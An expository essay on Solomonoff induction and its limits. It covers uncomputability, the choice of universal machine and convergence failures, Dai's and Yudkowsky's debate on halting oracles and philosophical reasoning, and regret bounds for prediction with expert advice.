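The theory of computation has an older example of this move. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, … that return a number for every whole number. Then g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be such a function, but it would differ from f₁ at 1, from f₂ at 2 and so on, so it could not be on the list. So no program can list them all. A program can, however, list all programs, including those that run forever on some inputs. If g is defined from this list in the same way, its program is on the list, say in place j, and the definition requires g(j) = g(j) + 1. The program never finishes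 on input j, so g(j) has no value and there is no contradiction.

Semimeasures allow the same kind of gap in probabilities, because they cover programs that print x and then nothing more. A program can list all the machines that may behave this way, so it can also approximate M. It runs all inputs to the universal machine in parallel, and whenever an input of length ℓ makes the machine print x, the program adds 2^(−ℓ) to its estimate of M(x). The estimate never falls and converges to M(x). M therefore belongs to the enlarged class, and it dominates every other member.

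This blocks the simple diagonal argument. To write the bit to which M gives the lower probability, an opponent has to establish that this probability is low, but a rising estimate gives only a lower bound.

Sterkenburg considers semimeasures mainly a formal device for getting a class with a universal member. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends, or even that the universe ends. Sterkenburg finds this hard to reconcile with the idea that bits can encode anything, since that would include the end of the universe.

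### Why M's predictions are harder to compute than M

A prediction is a ratio, M(x1)/M(x). The estimates of both numbers rise over time, so their ratio can rise or fall. Suppose the search first finds a six-bit program that prints x1. Both estimates are then 1/64, and their ratio is 1. Next, it finds a five-bit program that prints x0, which raises the estimate of M(x) to 3/64 and lowers the ratio to 1/3. Much later, a slow four-bit program prints x1, which raises the estimates of M(x1) and M(x) to 5/64 and 7/64, and the ratio to 5/7.

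Leike and Hutter proved that no program can approximate M's predictions from below. Sterkenburg's simpler proof is close to Putnam's original argument. If such a program existed, we could run it in parallel on strings of ones of every length until it established, for some length, that M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. The search must succeed, because M learns the all-ones sequence. We would write down that many ones and then a 0. We would then search for a number of further ones after which M again gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, and write those ones and another 0. A program could repeat this forever, producing a computable sequence that might begin 111011111011. But M would give the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 before every 0, and so infinitely often, which contradicts its reliability on computable sequences. A rising estimate is enough this time, because the search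 only has to establish that a probability is above 1/2.

Leike and Hutter show that no program can approximate M's predictions from below. Their proof uses M's failure on certain sequences in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. On one such sequence, M's probabilities for the repeats keep dropping below some fixed level less than 1. If a program could approximate M's predictions from below, M's class would contain a semimeasure that matched M's predictions for the odd-numbered bits and gave every repeat probability 1. M would have to dominate this semimeasure, so the ratio of M's probability to the semimeasure's would have to stay above some positive constant. But that ratio is the product of M's probabilities for the repeats, which tends to zero on this sequence.

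M's predictions are *limit-computable*. A program can produce estimates that converge to the right probability, but it can't determine when an estimate is within a given distance of it. Leike and Hutter compare this to an algorithm that people can stop at any time to get a preliminary answer. The answer is good if the algorithm has run long enough, but people don't know how long that is. M is still limit-computable when it is rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. Leike and Hutter also consider removing the contribution of all programs that eventually stop printing. The remaining probabilities would add up to 1 after multiplication by a constant, but on some universal machines they are not even limit-computable.

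Enlarging the class again, to all limit-computable predictors, does not yield a universal member, because every limit-computable predictor has a limit-computable diagonal sequence. Sterkenburg shows that the two diagonal arguments together rule out the same strategy at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable functions.

Anyone who wants to use M's predictions also has to decide when to stop the computation and act on the current estimate. If a program makes this decision, the program and the estimates together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make the decision, Sterkenburg argues, M is not really attainable. He adds that someone who gives up computability altogether could just use the mixture of all computable measures. That mixture has ordinary probabilities and is reliable for every computable source, so it is unclear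 why semimeasures would be needed.

### Which universal machine?

M also depends on a choice of universal machine, and this choice can make its predictions useless over any finite period. Start with an ordinary universal machine and build a new one that reads its input until it finds either a 0 or a run of 1000 ones. If it finds a 0 first, it copies the rest of its input to its output. If it finds 1000 ones, it runs the ordinary machine on the rest. The new machine can run every program the ordinary one can, so it is universal too. When its input is random, the first case has probability 1 − 2^(−1000) and produces fair coin tosses. Its universal mixture is therefore

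M′(x) = (1 − 2^(−1000))·2^(−n) + 2^(−1000)·M(x)

where n is the length of x and M is the ordinary machine's mixture. Now suppose that every bit is 0. The coin's term is the larger one until 2^(−n) falls below about 2^(−1000)·M(x), so for roughly the first thousand zeros M′ gives a probability of about 1/2 to each possible next bit. Every theorem about M holds for M′ too, with description lengths up to 1000 bits longer. We could also use a trillion ones instead of a thousand. For any finite stretch of data, some universal machine has a mixture that does no better on it than coin tossing.

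Other machines favour a particular wrong pattern. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) compares two machines. On the "natural" machine, an endless run of zeros has a shorter program than ten zeros followed by ones. On the "gruesome" machine, the sequence that switches to ones has the shorter program. The name comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word *grue*, which describes things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All the emeralds anyone has seen are both green and grue. Whether "the next emerald is green" or "the next emerald is grue" has the shorter description depends on which words the language takes as basic.

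Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls the formal identification of natural universal machines the most important of its open problems and probably the hardest. Averaging over all universal machines might look like a way to avoid the choice. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* studies such averages, with a *hyperprior* that gives each machine a weight, and proves that they are the same family of mixtures as before. An average of universal mixtures is a universal mixture, since one can multiply out the weights. The converse holds as well. Any universal mixture M already contains the average A as one of its hypotheses, because it contains everything in its class. Remove a small part δ of A's weight and rescale what remains to get another universal mixture, M*. Then

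M = (1 − δ)·M* + δ·A

which is an average over machines with most of its weight on one of them. So even a gruesome machine's mixture is an average over all machines under some hyperprior. Anyone who averages has to choose a hyperprior instead of a machine. As the paper puts it, a class of natural machines with useful properties would have to exclude arbitrary weights on machines.

The hierarchical version does let other sequences change the weights on machines. If the sequences in a dataset are independent samples from one source, the method's total extra log loss is at most minus the logarithm of the source's weight in the hyperprior, so its average extra loss per sequence tends to zero as the number of sequences grows. Past data can then help choose a machine, but the hyperprior determines how much data is needed.

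The usual defence of M is that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering. Any two universal mixtures dominate each other, so anything with probability zero under one also has probability zero under the other. If we rescale them into ordinary probabilities, a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that, with probability 1, their predictions about the rest of the sequence converge. On the all-zeros sequence, for example, the predictions of M and M′ are close after somewhat more than a thousand bits. Neth grants that this convergence provides some objectivity in the long run, but it gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green after a finite number of green ones.

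### Where convergence fails

"With probability 1" also allows exceptions. Sterkenburg notes that for every pair of universal mixtures, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, show that at least some universal mixtures fail to converge to the source μ on some sequences that are typical of μ. Typical here means *Martin-Löf random*. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every test of randomness that a program can carry out, such as having the right long-run frequencies. An endless run of zeros from a fair coin, for example, fails that test. Equivalently, M's probability for the sequence's beginnings never exceeds μ's by more than a constant factor. The sequences with this property have probability 1 under μ. Two published proofs stated that M converges to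 μ on all of them, but Hutter and Muchnik point out that both proofs were mistaken.

Their counterexample is a sequence that is Martin-Löf random for the fair coin. They construct a semimeasure for this sequence and compare any universal mixture M with an equal blend of M and the new semimeasure. The blend is also universal, because it is always at least half of M. They prove that at least one of the two keeps making errors above some fixed size on this sequence. An earlier version of the paper, *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, reports that mixing in an arbitrarily small amount of a bad semimeasure can destroy convergence.

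Hutter and Muchnik left open whether every universal mixture has such a failure. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports later work by Lattimore and Hutter showing that convergence does not hold in general for all Martin-Löf random sequences. Hutter and Muchnik did find a semi-computable mixture that converges on all of them, but it is not universal and leaves out many of the semimeasures that M includes.

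The regret bound does not prevent such failures. Suppose a rival loses 1/t bits at step t. It converges, because its probabilities for the actual bits tend to 1, but its total loss grows without limit and reaches about 14.4 bits after a million steps. Another predictor could give the actual bit a probability of 1/2 at 14 of those steps and 1 at all the others, and its total loss would be only 14 bits. If it kept making one such error each time the rival's total grew by another bit, its regret would never be positive, but it would never converge. The regret bound guarantees convergence on a sequence only if some rival's total loss on that sequence stays finite. This holds for computable sequences, because a program that prints the sequence has no loss.

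### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of M usually answer the objection that it depends on the choice of machine by appealing to convergence. They usually answer the objection that it is uncomputable by saying that people can use computable approximations instead. Neth argues that these two answers cannot be combined.

Two universal mixtures converge because each dominates the other. Computable approximations need not dominate each other. A computable measure p gives its own diagonal sequence probability zero, because each new bit at least halves the probability of the sequence so far. Another computable measure p′ can give that sequence positive probability. For example, the diagonal sequence of the fair coin is endless zeros. A predictor that is certain of endless zeros gives this sequence probability 1, while the coin gives it probability zero, however many zeros have already appeared. Neth cites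 a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that applies when one prior gives probability zero to something to which another gives positive probability. The second prior must then give positive probability to a future in which the two move towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence.

So anyone who relies on approximations loses the assurance that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate, and must also choose between methods of approximation. Insisting on convergence means accepting a method that nobody can use. Neth considers whether a rule about acceptable approximations could make all the permitted ones agree. But they would then all give probability zero to the same computable sequences, and universal induction was meant to avoid such assumptions.

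One reply is that a person's real prior is M, and that the approximations are tools for working out what M recommends. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem if anyone could have an uncomputable prior like M. He doubts that a person or machine can, because it seems plausible that physical systems can represent and act on only computable priors. Whether they can depends on what it means to have a prior, which he leaves open.

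*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* in effect accepts that its method cannot be run. It treats the method as an upper bound on what trained predictors can achieve, and does not take uncomputability to make the model useless.

Neth's argument shows that agreement between approximations isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that agreement is unlikely. Two approximations that people would build in practice might agree on every sequence they're applied to. The theorems about M, however, give no reason to expect this, so any reason would have to come from knowledge of those approximations and sequences.

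### Is M still a gold standard?

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability could serve as a "gold standard" for induction systems even though it is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter hold a similar view, but add that an ideal is useless if ordinary computers cannot approximate it, so it must be at least limit-computable, which M is. Similarly, some epistemologists describe norms that real people can approach but not satisfy.

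Sterkenburg doubts that M offers much guidance of this kind, even on whether to prefer simple hypotheses. An example illustrates his objection to Rathmanner and Hutter's defence of Occam's razor. Suppose the random input to the universal machine comes from a coin that lands on 1 with probability 0.7. Ten ones are then nearly 4,800 times as probable as ten zeros, although both inputs have the same length. Yet using such coins gives the same family of mixtures as before, with the same guarantees.

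A weak preference for simplicity follows from dominance. Only finitely many hypotheses can have weights above any given level, so nearly all long descriptions must get little weight. But this holds on every universal machine, including those that give grue-like hypotheses short descriptions, and it doesn't determine which of two short hypotheses to prefer.

Sterkenburg's objection to the gold standard is similar. The usual way to approximate M is to limit the number of programs and the time that each may run. But for any computable predictor, one can design a universal machine on which only that predictor appears within the limits, which makes it an approximation of that machine's M. So we learn nothing about a learning method from the fact that it approximates M. The advice to approximate M also leaves open which M to approximate and which approximations are better in the short run, and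 no computable approximation keeps M's universal reliability. He thinks the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible. He would rather people think hard about the assumptions that their methods inevitably involve.

His construction chooses the machine after seeing the predictor. If we fix a machine first, approximations to its M do differ in quality, and we can measure the difference, as Li and Teng do when they bound the errors of a predictor whose average loss is close to M's. M is then a useful gold standard for comparing methods, but the comparison depends on the assumptions the chosen machine contains. The guarantees cannot justify choosing that machine, because they hold equally for all universal machines.

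## Does universal induction already cover philosophical reasoners?

Philosophical reasoning may not need a guarantee of its own, because M predicts nearly as well as every computable predictor. If a computer could in principle reason as a philosopher does, then some predictor in the mixture makes the same predictions as the philosopher, and the existing theorem guarantees that M does nearly as well.

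Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a discussion that Dai (2009) opened with *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. Dai had written that there is no reason to assume, as universal induction does, that the universe is computable. Yudkowsky replied that universal induction aims to do better than any computable probability distribution a person could put over the universe, whether or not the universe is computable. A person can think about things that no computer can calculate, but if the thinking itself is computable, "your ratiocinations appear somewhere in Solomonoff induction."

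### A philosopher as a predictor

In his argument, Yudkowsky treats M as a way of pooling predictors rather than as a list of theories about the world. Sterkenburg shows how to write any Bayesian mixture this way. The mixture's probability for the next bit is an average of the predictors' probabilities, with more weight on predictors that have done well so far. Sterkenburg compares this to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever success is possible.

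The regret bound applies to a philosopher only if M receives the same observations and the philosopher gives a probability for every bit. The bound also depends on the length of the shortest program that makes the philosopher's predictions. Suppose this program had to simulate the whole person and was 10 trillion bits long. Someone who predicted one bit per second for eighty years would make only about 2.5 billion predictions, and would lose 2.5 billion bits by always assigning probability 1/2, so a bound of 10 trillion bits on M's regret would guarantee nothing. But the program need not simulate the person. If the philosopher's views lead to a simple betting rule, the program is short and the bound is low.

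Dai accepted the argument as far as prediction goes. He agreed that a computable human couldn't beat M in a prediction game, and that coming to believe in uncomputable physics didn't seem to help. The forum post *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* states that the human's advantage in log loss is at most a constant, even in an uncomputable universe that favours the human. Dai thought a person who used uncomputable physics to think uncomputable thoughts might be an exception. Abram Demski, whose views had prompted Dai's post, added that Yudkowsky's argument does not single out M, because other uncomputable distributions dominate M.

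### The halting-oracle story

Dai had doubts about universal induction before this exchange. In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) tells a story about the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding, for any given program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. No program can solve it for all programs. A device that could is called a *halting oracle*.

In the story, aliens tell people that some laws of physics are uncomputable and offer to sell them halting oracles, black boxes that answer one question an hour. The aliens hand over a free sample, but nobody may look inside. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong, and many people are ready to buy one. But the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses a universal prior. It declares that halting oracles have probability zero, so the sample must have answered every question correctly by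 chance.

Suppose we ask the box about every program in a numbered list, in order, and write 1 for "halts" and 0 for "never halts". If the box is an oracle, no program can print this infinite sequence, so M gives it probability zero. Bayes' rule multiplies weights, so no evidence can raise a weight of zero. Dai thinks some evidence would make people stop rejecting uncomputable phenomena, and concludes that the universal prior does not fully capture our intuitive notion of induction.

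A prior based on more powerful machines has the same problem at a higher level. A mixture over programs that can consult a halting oracle would include the aliens' box. But these programs cannot solve their own halting problem, so an oracle for that problem would get probability zero. Dai had earlier proposed to avoid this series of levels by measuring the length of descriptions in the language of set theory instead of the length of programs. With an alphabet of n symbols, each description of length l adds n^(−l) to the weight of whatever it describes. He then realised that this prior gives probability zero to a device that can decide the truth of every statement in set theory. He ended by asking whether induction is impossible to formalise, whether people have just not found the right formalism, or whether our intuition is wrong.

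### What M predicts about the box

The story makes M look worse at prediction than it is. Suppose the scientists ask only about programs whose behaviour they already know, and record a 1 for each correct answer. Their record is 1111…, one of the simplest sequences. M soon assigns a probability close to 1 to the next answer being correct, so an AI that used M would not expect the box to start failing.

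For example, a pool might contain two predictors, a sceptic that gives each answer a probability of 1/2 of being correct and a believer that gives it 0.99. The sceptic starts with a weight of 0.999 and the believer with 0.001. Twenty correct answers multiply the odds in favour of the believer by 1.98^20, or about 858,000, which raises its weight to about 0.999. The pool then gives the next answer a probability of about 0.99 of being correct.

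But the weight belongs to the rule "always answer 0.99" and not to any reason for following it. Someone could follow this rule because they think the box is a halting oracle, or because they think it is an ordinary computer that runs each program for a very long time and then guesses that any program still running will never stop. M's class contains the second explanation, so the AI doesn't have to attribute the box's success to chance.

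M even does well on questions that nobody can answer independently, such as the box's questions about whether each of the first million programs halts. Anyone who knew how many of them halt could recover every answer by running them all in parallel until that many had stopped, because the rest never will. A program that does this needs only a fixed routine, the number of programs and the number that halt, and each number takes about 20 bits. M includes this program however long it takes to run. M's total loss on the million answers is therefore at most about 40 bits plus the length of the routine, compared with a million bits for somebody who always answers 1/2. For a billion answers, the 40 bits become about 60. The total loss grows without limit, because no hypothesis in M's class is right about every program, but the average loss per answer tends to zero.

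M can also use the box's answers to predict other things. The discussion of *Does Solomonoff always win?* considers Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. No program can compute its digits. M comes to give each possible next bit a probability of 1/2, so a rival with private access to a halting oracle could beat it. If M receives the oracle's answers too, it can learn to predict Ω from them. Suppose a program adds up the probabilities of halting programs and stops when the total exceeds 1/2. We could ask the oracle whether this program ever stops. The answer gives the first bit of Ω, and similar questions give the others. Working out Ω from these answers is a computable strategy, so M's regret relative to it is bounded.

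Dominance is thus a guarantee about M's predictions, and it covers a belief only to the extent that predictions depend on it. The claim that the box is right about every program goes beyond any finite record of its answers, and M can match the bets of people who believe the claim while giving the claim itself no weight. The AI's position would also be odd because no computer can calculate M's predictions, so a physical AI that really used M would itself be an uncomputable phenomenon.

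### Tarski's theorem and Berry's paradox

Dai (2012), in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, gives two arguments that every formal prior leaves out something we would take seriously. One uses Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal system cannot define truth for its own sentences. Suppose a prior gives weight to everything some powerful logic can describe and nothing else, and an alien claims to have a device that decides the truth of any sentence in that logic. The logic cannot describe this device, because the description would define truth for the logic's own sentences, so the prior gives the alien's claim probability zero. Dai thinks we would give it a small but positive probability.

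A commenter replied that zero is correct because the device is inconceivable. Someone could ask it whether the universe implies that the device will answer "no" to this question, and neither "yes" nor "no" would be right. Dai answered that his device evaluates only sentences of the logic. Describing a universe that contains the device takes a richer language, so the sentences it evaluates are about something simpler than that universe.

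Dai's other argument uses *Berry's paradox*, in which a phrase like "the smallest whole number that nobody can define in under twenty words" seems to define that number in under twenty words. The probabilities in any distribution P over the whole numbers add up to 1, so for any threshold above zero, some numbers must have probabilities below it. Dai uses the threshold 1/3↑↑↑3, where 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. Let x be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below this threshold. That sentence is a short description of x, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give x a much higher probability than P does. Since this is true of every P, no distribution can favour everything with a short description.

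M avoids the contradiction because only programs count as descriptions, and when P is M, no program can find x. A commenter objected on these grounds. Dai replied that a correct formalisation of induction should count the short description anyway, because some uncomputable physics might let somebody build a device that finds x and shows it to us. Another commenter answered that we should then redefine "computable" to include whatever the device produces. But the redefinition would give a new distribution with its own x.

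Demski asked whether the argument depends on the assumption that short descriptions deserve high probabilities. Dai responded with a version that uses only dominance. For each n, a new distribution P′ gives probability 1/3^n to the smallest number to which P gives less than 1/3↑↑↑n. The ratio of P′'s probability to P's grows without limit as n increases, so P does not dominate P′. Defining P′ takes a language at most one level above the one that defines P in Tarski's hierarchy, where each language can define truth for the one below it.

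Both arguments extend the diagonal argument from what programs can compute to what languages can define. Neither refutes Yudkowsky's point, because a person who takes x seriously may still bet in a computable way. Both also apply to people. If a person's degrees of belief formed a fixed, definable distribution, that distribution would have its own x. So either people's beliefs also leave something out, or they don't form such a distribution. Dai's stories suggest that people would accept an oracle after enough evidence, but they don't provide a consistent set of probabilities that would lead people to do so.

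### Better bets without better predictions

Dai also argues that a person who can reason about uncomputable numbers may make better decisions than someone who relies on M. The *busy beaver* number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) with n states can take before stopping when it starts on a blank tape. BB(n) eventually grows faster than any function that a program can compute. Suppose somebody believes that the next symbol is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct guess of 0 pays BB(101). They can work out that the expected payoff is above 1 even if they can't calculate either number.

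Yudkowsky asked for a more natural example, without an opponent smarter than the predictor. Dai proposed a game in which players bet on a sequence of BB(1) ones and a 0, then BB(2) ones and a 0, then BB(4) ones and a 0, and so on. In each round, a bet on 1 pays 2^(−100) whatever the bit is, and a bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A player should therefore bet on 0 only if the probability of a 0 is above 2^(−100).

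Someone who knows the rule behind the sequence can prove that always betting on 1 earns more in the long run than always betting on 0, because the runs of ones soon become so long that their tiny payoffs add up to far more than 1 before the next 0 arrives. A player who relies on M earns less than someone who always bets on 1. After a 0, M gives a probability above 2^(−100) to another 0 in rounds with short descriptions, for example when the next run would be twice as long as the last one, or the square of its length. The player bets on 0 in these rounds and is always wrong, because the next busy beaver number in the sequence has no short description, even for someone who knows the earlier ones. Each failed bet costs only 2^(−100), but every run brings more of them, so the player's shortfall grows without limit. Dai also describes a sequence whose runs grow much more slowly, to address the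 possible objection that these failures become too rare.

This result is consistent with the regret bound, which concerns log loss. A player who relies on a predictor that always gives 0 a probability of 2^(−101) always bets on 1 and earns more than a player who relies on M. Yet the predictor's total log loss becomes far larger than M's, because it incurs a small loss on every 1 in an enormous run, whereas M's probability for 0 shrinks as the run continues. M's lower log loss doesn't increase its player's earnings, because the bet depends only on whether the probability of 0 is above 2^(−100). Hutter's bound for decisions doesn't apply, because it assumes a computable source.

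The regret bound holds even against rivals with inside knowledge, so a comparable guarantee for decisions would have to hold here too, even though the person knows the rule and M does not. Yudkowsky later said he found part of Dai's argument potentially convincing. He thought symbolic reasoning might lead to better decisions in an uncomputable world, but not to better predictions of sensory experience.

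### Which philosophical questions yield predictions?

M's guarantee matters for a philosophical question only if different answers to it lead to different predictions. Suppose one hypothesis describes a universe that runs on its own, and another describes the same universe as a simulation whose makers never interfere. Both hypotheses assign the same probability to any given string, so each new bit multiplies their weights by the same number and the ratio between them never changes. If the program for the simulation is 20 bits longer, the odds against it are always about a million to one. Another universal machine could reverse those odds. So when Dai asks what universal induction implies about a creator or about whether we live in a simulation, part of the answer is that the odds under M can depend entirely on the choice of machine. If the makers did sometimes interfere, the hypotheses would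 make different predictions and evidence could favor one of them.

Questions about what philosophers will say do yield predictions. Given enough philosophy journals, M could predict well what the next article on the moral standing of insects will conclude. M would use the arguments in earlier articles only to predict what comes next, whether or not they were sound, and it could predict perfectly even if every author was wrong.

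A class of reasoners can easily include a philosopher who has all the right answers. In the 2009 discussion, Dai suggested a language containing every truth that a computable mind can prove. Demski pointed out that it would contain every truth that anyone can state in a finite sentence, because for each truth there is a computable logic that just prints it. He added that the difficulty is knowing which axioms are true. Similarly, M's class contains a program for every possible list of answers to a finite set of philosophical questions, but without feedback, M cannot learn which list is right.

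Questions that do yield clear predictions tend not to stay in philosophy. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. A commenter on Dai's *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) observes that once a philosophical question has a definitive answer, it becomes part of science or mathematics, as happened with the physical sciences. Another gives the example of psychology, noting that William James's *Principles of Psychology* mixes experimental results with arguments about minds and souls. M's guarantee is therefore most useful for the philosophical questions closest to becoming part of science or mathematics.

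### Could an agent discover that its prior is wrong?

In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai claims that an agent that maximises expected utility using the universal prior could not realise that the prior is wrong. He treats such an agent as an example of a highly intelligent mind that cannot do philosophy, and asks why people are different. He considers three possible explanations. Almost all possible minds may be able to do philosophy, with utility maximisers being unusual, evolution may have produced the ability as a side effect of selecting for something else, or people may just have been lucky.

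One commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* asked what it would mean for such an agent to realise this, since the prior itself determines how the agent's beliefs change. Under log loss, if an agent uses its own distribution to evaluate another predictor, that predictor's expected extra loss is a relative entropy, which is never negative. So the agent never expects another predictor to do better than it does. It could correctly predict that philosophers will call its prior wrong, and this would still give it no reason to change the prior.

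In the comments, Yudkowsky repeated his earlier reply that the agent would predict the black box as well as any human could, and would be as good at using its answers to predict the rest of the universe, because "the human is in there somewhere." He recommended thinking of the agent's hypotheses as methods of prediction, including every method a computer could carry out, rather than as models of the universe. This is a good answer to the charge that the agent predicts badly, but the agent still lacks the belief that the box is an oracle. Whether that matters depends partly on what the agent values. If its utility depends only on what it observes, beliefs that lead to the same predictions also lead to the same choices. But if it cares about facts it will never observe, such as whether a certain program runs forever, a missing hypothesis could change what it does.

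Vladimir Nesov proposed extending the universal prior from programs to logical languages, where each statement's weight would depend on the length of the shortest equivalent statement. He expected this to handle halting oracles. It may, but Dai's argument from Tarski's theorem would apply to any language Nesov chose.

Dai also suggests that if the universal prior is wrong, this is an objective truth and not a peculiarity of human minds, so a mind that could not see it would be defective. He is less confident that ethics contains objective truths, and he asks how we could tell whether his intuition about the prior is correct. A commenter who returned to *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* after eight years argued instead that people like to find simple approximations to things, including their own decision-making, and that we call the most general of these approximations philosophy. On this view,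 a creature that made decisions differently might have the same philosophical skills but reach different ideas.

Another commenter pointed out that people would never notice a blind spot that concealed itself, as the agent's does. The errors people have found in their own reasoning are only the ones they were able to notice, so finding them does not show that people are free of the kind of error Dai attributes to the agent.

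## What would a guarantee for philosophical reasoning have to state?

The guarantees for M apply to philosophers' predictions, but not to whether their answers to philosophical questions are right. A guarantee about answers would need its own theorem. The proofs for M derive a bound from an observed sequence, a class of hypotheses, a prior and a loss. The table lists the closest thing philosophy has to each of these.

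| Part of the theorem | What it is for M | Nearest counterpart in philosophy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence, as evidence | The bits so far | Arguments, thought experiments and intuitions | Filled |
| Sequence, as a check | The next bit, seen after the prediction | Right answers that arrive after philosophers have given theirs | Empty |
| Class of hypotheses | Semimeasures that a program can approximate from below | Philosophical theories, or methods of reasoning | Disputed |
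| Prior | 2^(−K) | The plausibility of each theory before any evidence | Disputed |
| Loss | Log loss | A measure of how far an answer falls short | Disputed |
| Bound | K bits | A limit set by the complexity of the truth, or by the number of rival methods | Empty |

The sequence appears in two rows because the proof uses it both as the evidence for predictions and as the outcomes they are checked against. Philosophers have plenty of evidence to reason from, but someone who concludes that insects have moral standing does not later observe whether they do.

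Filling such a class with philosophical theories would be hard, because every hypothesis in M's class assigns a probability to every possible string of evidence, and most philosophical theories don't. Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, implies that a surgeon should kill one patient if this would save five others and have no further effects, but it assigns no probability to most people finding this wrong. To get one, we would have to add an assumption about how often intuitions match the moral truth.

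Suppose theory A agrees with seven out of ten intuitions and theory B with five. If intuitions are independent and right 80% of the time, this evidence multiplies the odds in favour of A by 16. If they are right 60% of the time, it multiplies them by 2.25. If they are right half the time, the odds don't change. Alex Zhu's suggestion that philosophy fits hypotheses to noisy intuitions therefore needs an assumption about how reliable and independent intuitions are, and philosophers disagree about what it should be.

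The proof works for any positive prior weights, but the weights matter most when evidence is scarce, as it is in much of philosophy. Philosophers also tend to build theories after they have heard the intuitions that the theories should explain. Any weights they chose now would already depend on the data, which would violate an assumption of the proof.

Philosophers also don't agree on how to score an answer. In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Ruthenis argues that philosophy lacks definitions precise enough to tell whether an attempt at it succeeded. He proposes that philosophical reasoning finds new *ontologies*, sets of concepts that divide a subject into parts people can study separately. Given a good ontology, learning about one part tells us almost nothing more about the others. For example, once we know a gear's material and speed of rotation, its fragments differ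 only in details such as small defects.

This suggests a loss that counts how many concepts an ontology uses and how much dependence it leaves unexplained. The theory that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston would score badly, because phlogiston needed a positive weight in some materials and a negative weight in metals. Such a loss would suit philosophy that turns into science. It is less clear how the loss would score an answer about the moral standing of insects, and Ruthenis leaves open how to choose the data that an ontology has to organise.

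### A finite bound on total error

The most ambitious guarantee would follow Solomonoff's theorem:

> If the right answers to a series of philosophical questions follow a pattern that can be described in k bits, the method's expected total error over the series is at most a fixed multiple of k.

This *finite-error guarantee* needs every row of the table, and its value depends on how complex the philosophical truth is. Suppose that a principle with a 500-bit description settles every moral question. A method like M would then give at most 500 wrong answers, however many questions it faced. But if the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions have no pattern, describing them takes about 1,000 bits, and the bound allows the method to get them all wrong. Some moral philosophers, the particularists, deny that any set of principles determines which acts are right. If they are correct, k might grow as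 fast as the number of questions.

A guarantee that limits the number of errors would have to state what counts as one question. M predicts one bit at a time, so its errors can be counted per bit, but philosophy has no standard unit. "Is lying wrong?" might be one question, or every lie anyone could tell might raise a separate one. If every lie counts, a method with a mistaken rule about lying makes millions of errors, so a finite-error guarantee would require it to correct the rule early. If only the general question counts, the method could keep the mistaken rule forever and make only one error.

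### Nearly as good as every method in a pool

A guarantee modelled on optimality would not assume that the truth is simple:

> Whatever the right answers are, the method's total loss on the first T questions exceeds that of each method in a given pool by at most an amount that grows more slowly than T.

This *near-optimality guarantee* has a well-developed mathematical model, called *prediction with expert advice*. In each round, a forecaster receives answers from N experts, gives its own answer, and then learns each expert's loss on a scale from 0 to 1. The experts can be anything that gives answers, such as people or programs, and the theory makes no assumption about how they reach those answers.

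In one good strategy, the forecaster starts every expert with a weight of 1. In each round, the forecaster picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and gives that expert's answer. After the round, the forecaster multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η·loss), where η is a small positive number that sets how quickly the weights change. Let L be the forecaster's expected total loss after T rounds, Lᵢ the total loss of expert i, and W the sum of the weights.

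The proof resembles the one from dominance. W is at least as large as any single weight, so it is at least e^(−ηLᵢ). A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, gives a limit in the other direction. If the forecaster's expected loss in a round is ℓ, that round multiplies W by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). Since W starts at N,

e^(−ηLᵢ) ≤ W ≤ N·e^(−ηL + η²T/8)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − Lᵢ ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

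The right side is smallest when η = √(8·ln N/T), and the forecaster's regret is then at most √(½·T·ln N).

With 100 experts, the regret is at most about 152 over 10,000 questions, or 0.015 per question, and at most about 10.7 over 50 questions, or 0.21 per question. A regret of 0.21 is large, since answering yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin gives an expected loss of only 0.5 per question. A philosopher with few questions and many methods to choose from would get little from the guarantee.

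For log loss, a mixture of 100 experts with equal weights has a regret of at most about 6.6 bits, however many rounds there are. No constant limit holds for bounded losses in general. Suppose one expert always answers 0, another always answers 1, and a fair coin decides each right answer. Over 10,000 rounds, any forecaster makes 5,000 errors on average. The better expert makes about 4,960 on average, because the coin usually lands on one side slightly more often. The average regret is therefore about 40, and the general bound for two experts is about 59.

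The random choice of expert also matters, because an opponent who knew the forecaster's next answer could make it wrong every time, as with guesses based on M. The bound assumes that the right answer in each round does not depend on the forecaster's random choice in that round. If experts give probabilities and the loss is the squared error, the forecaster can average their probabilities instead of randomising.

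### Schurz's meta-induction

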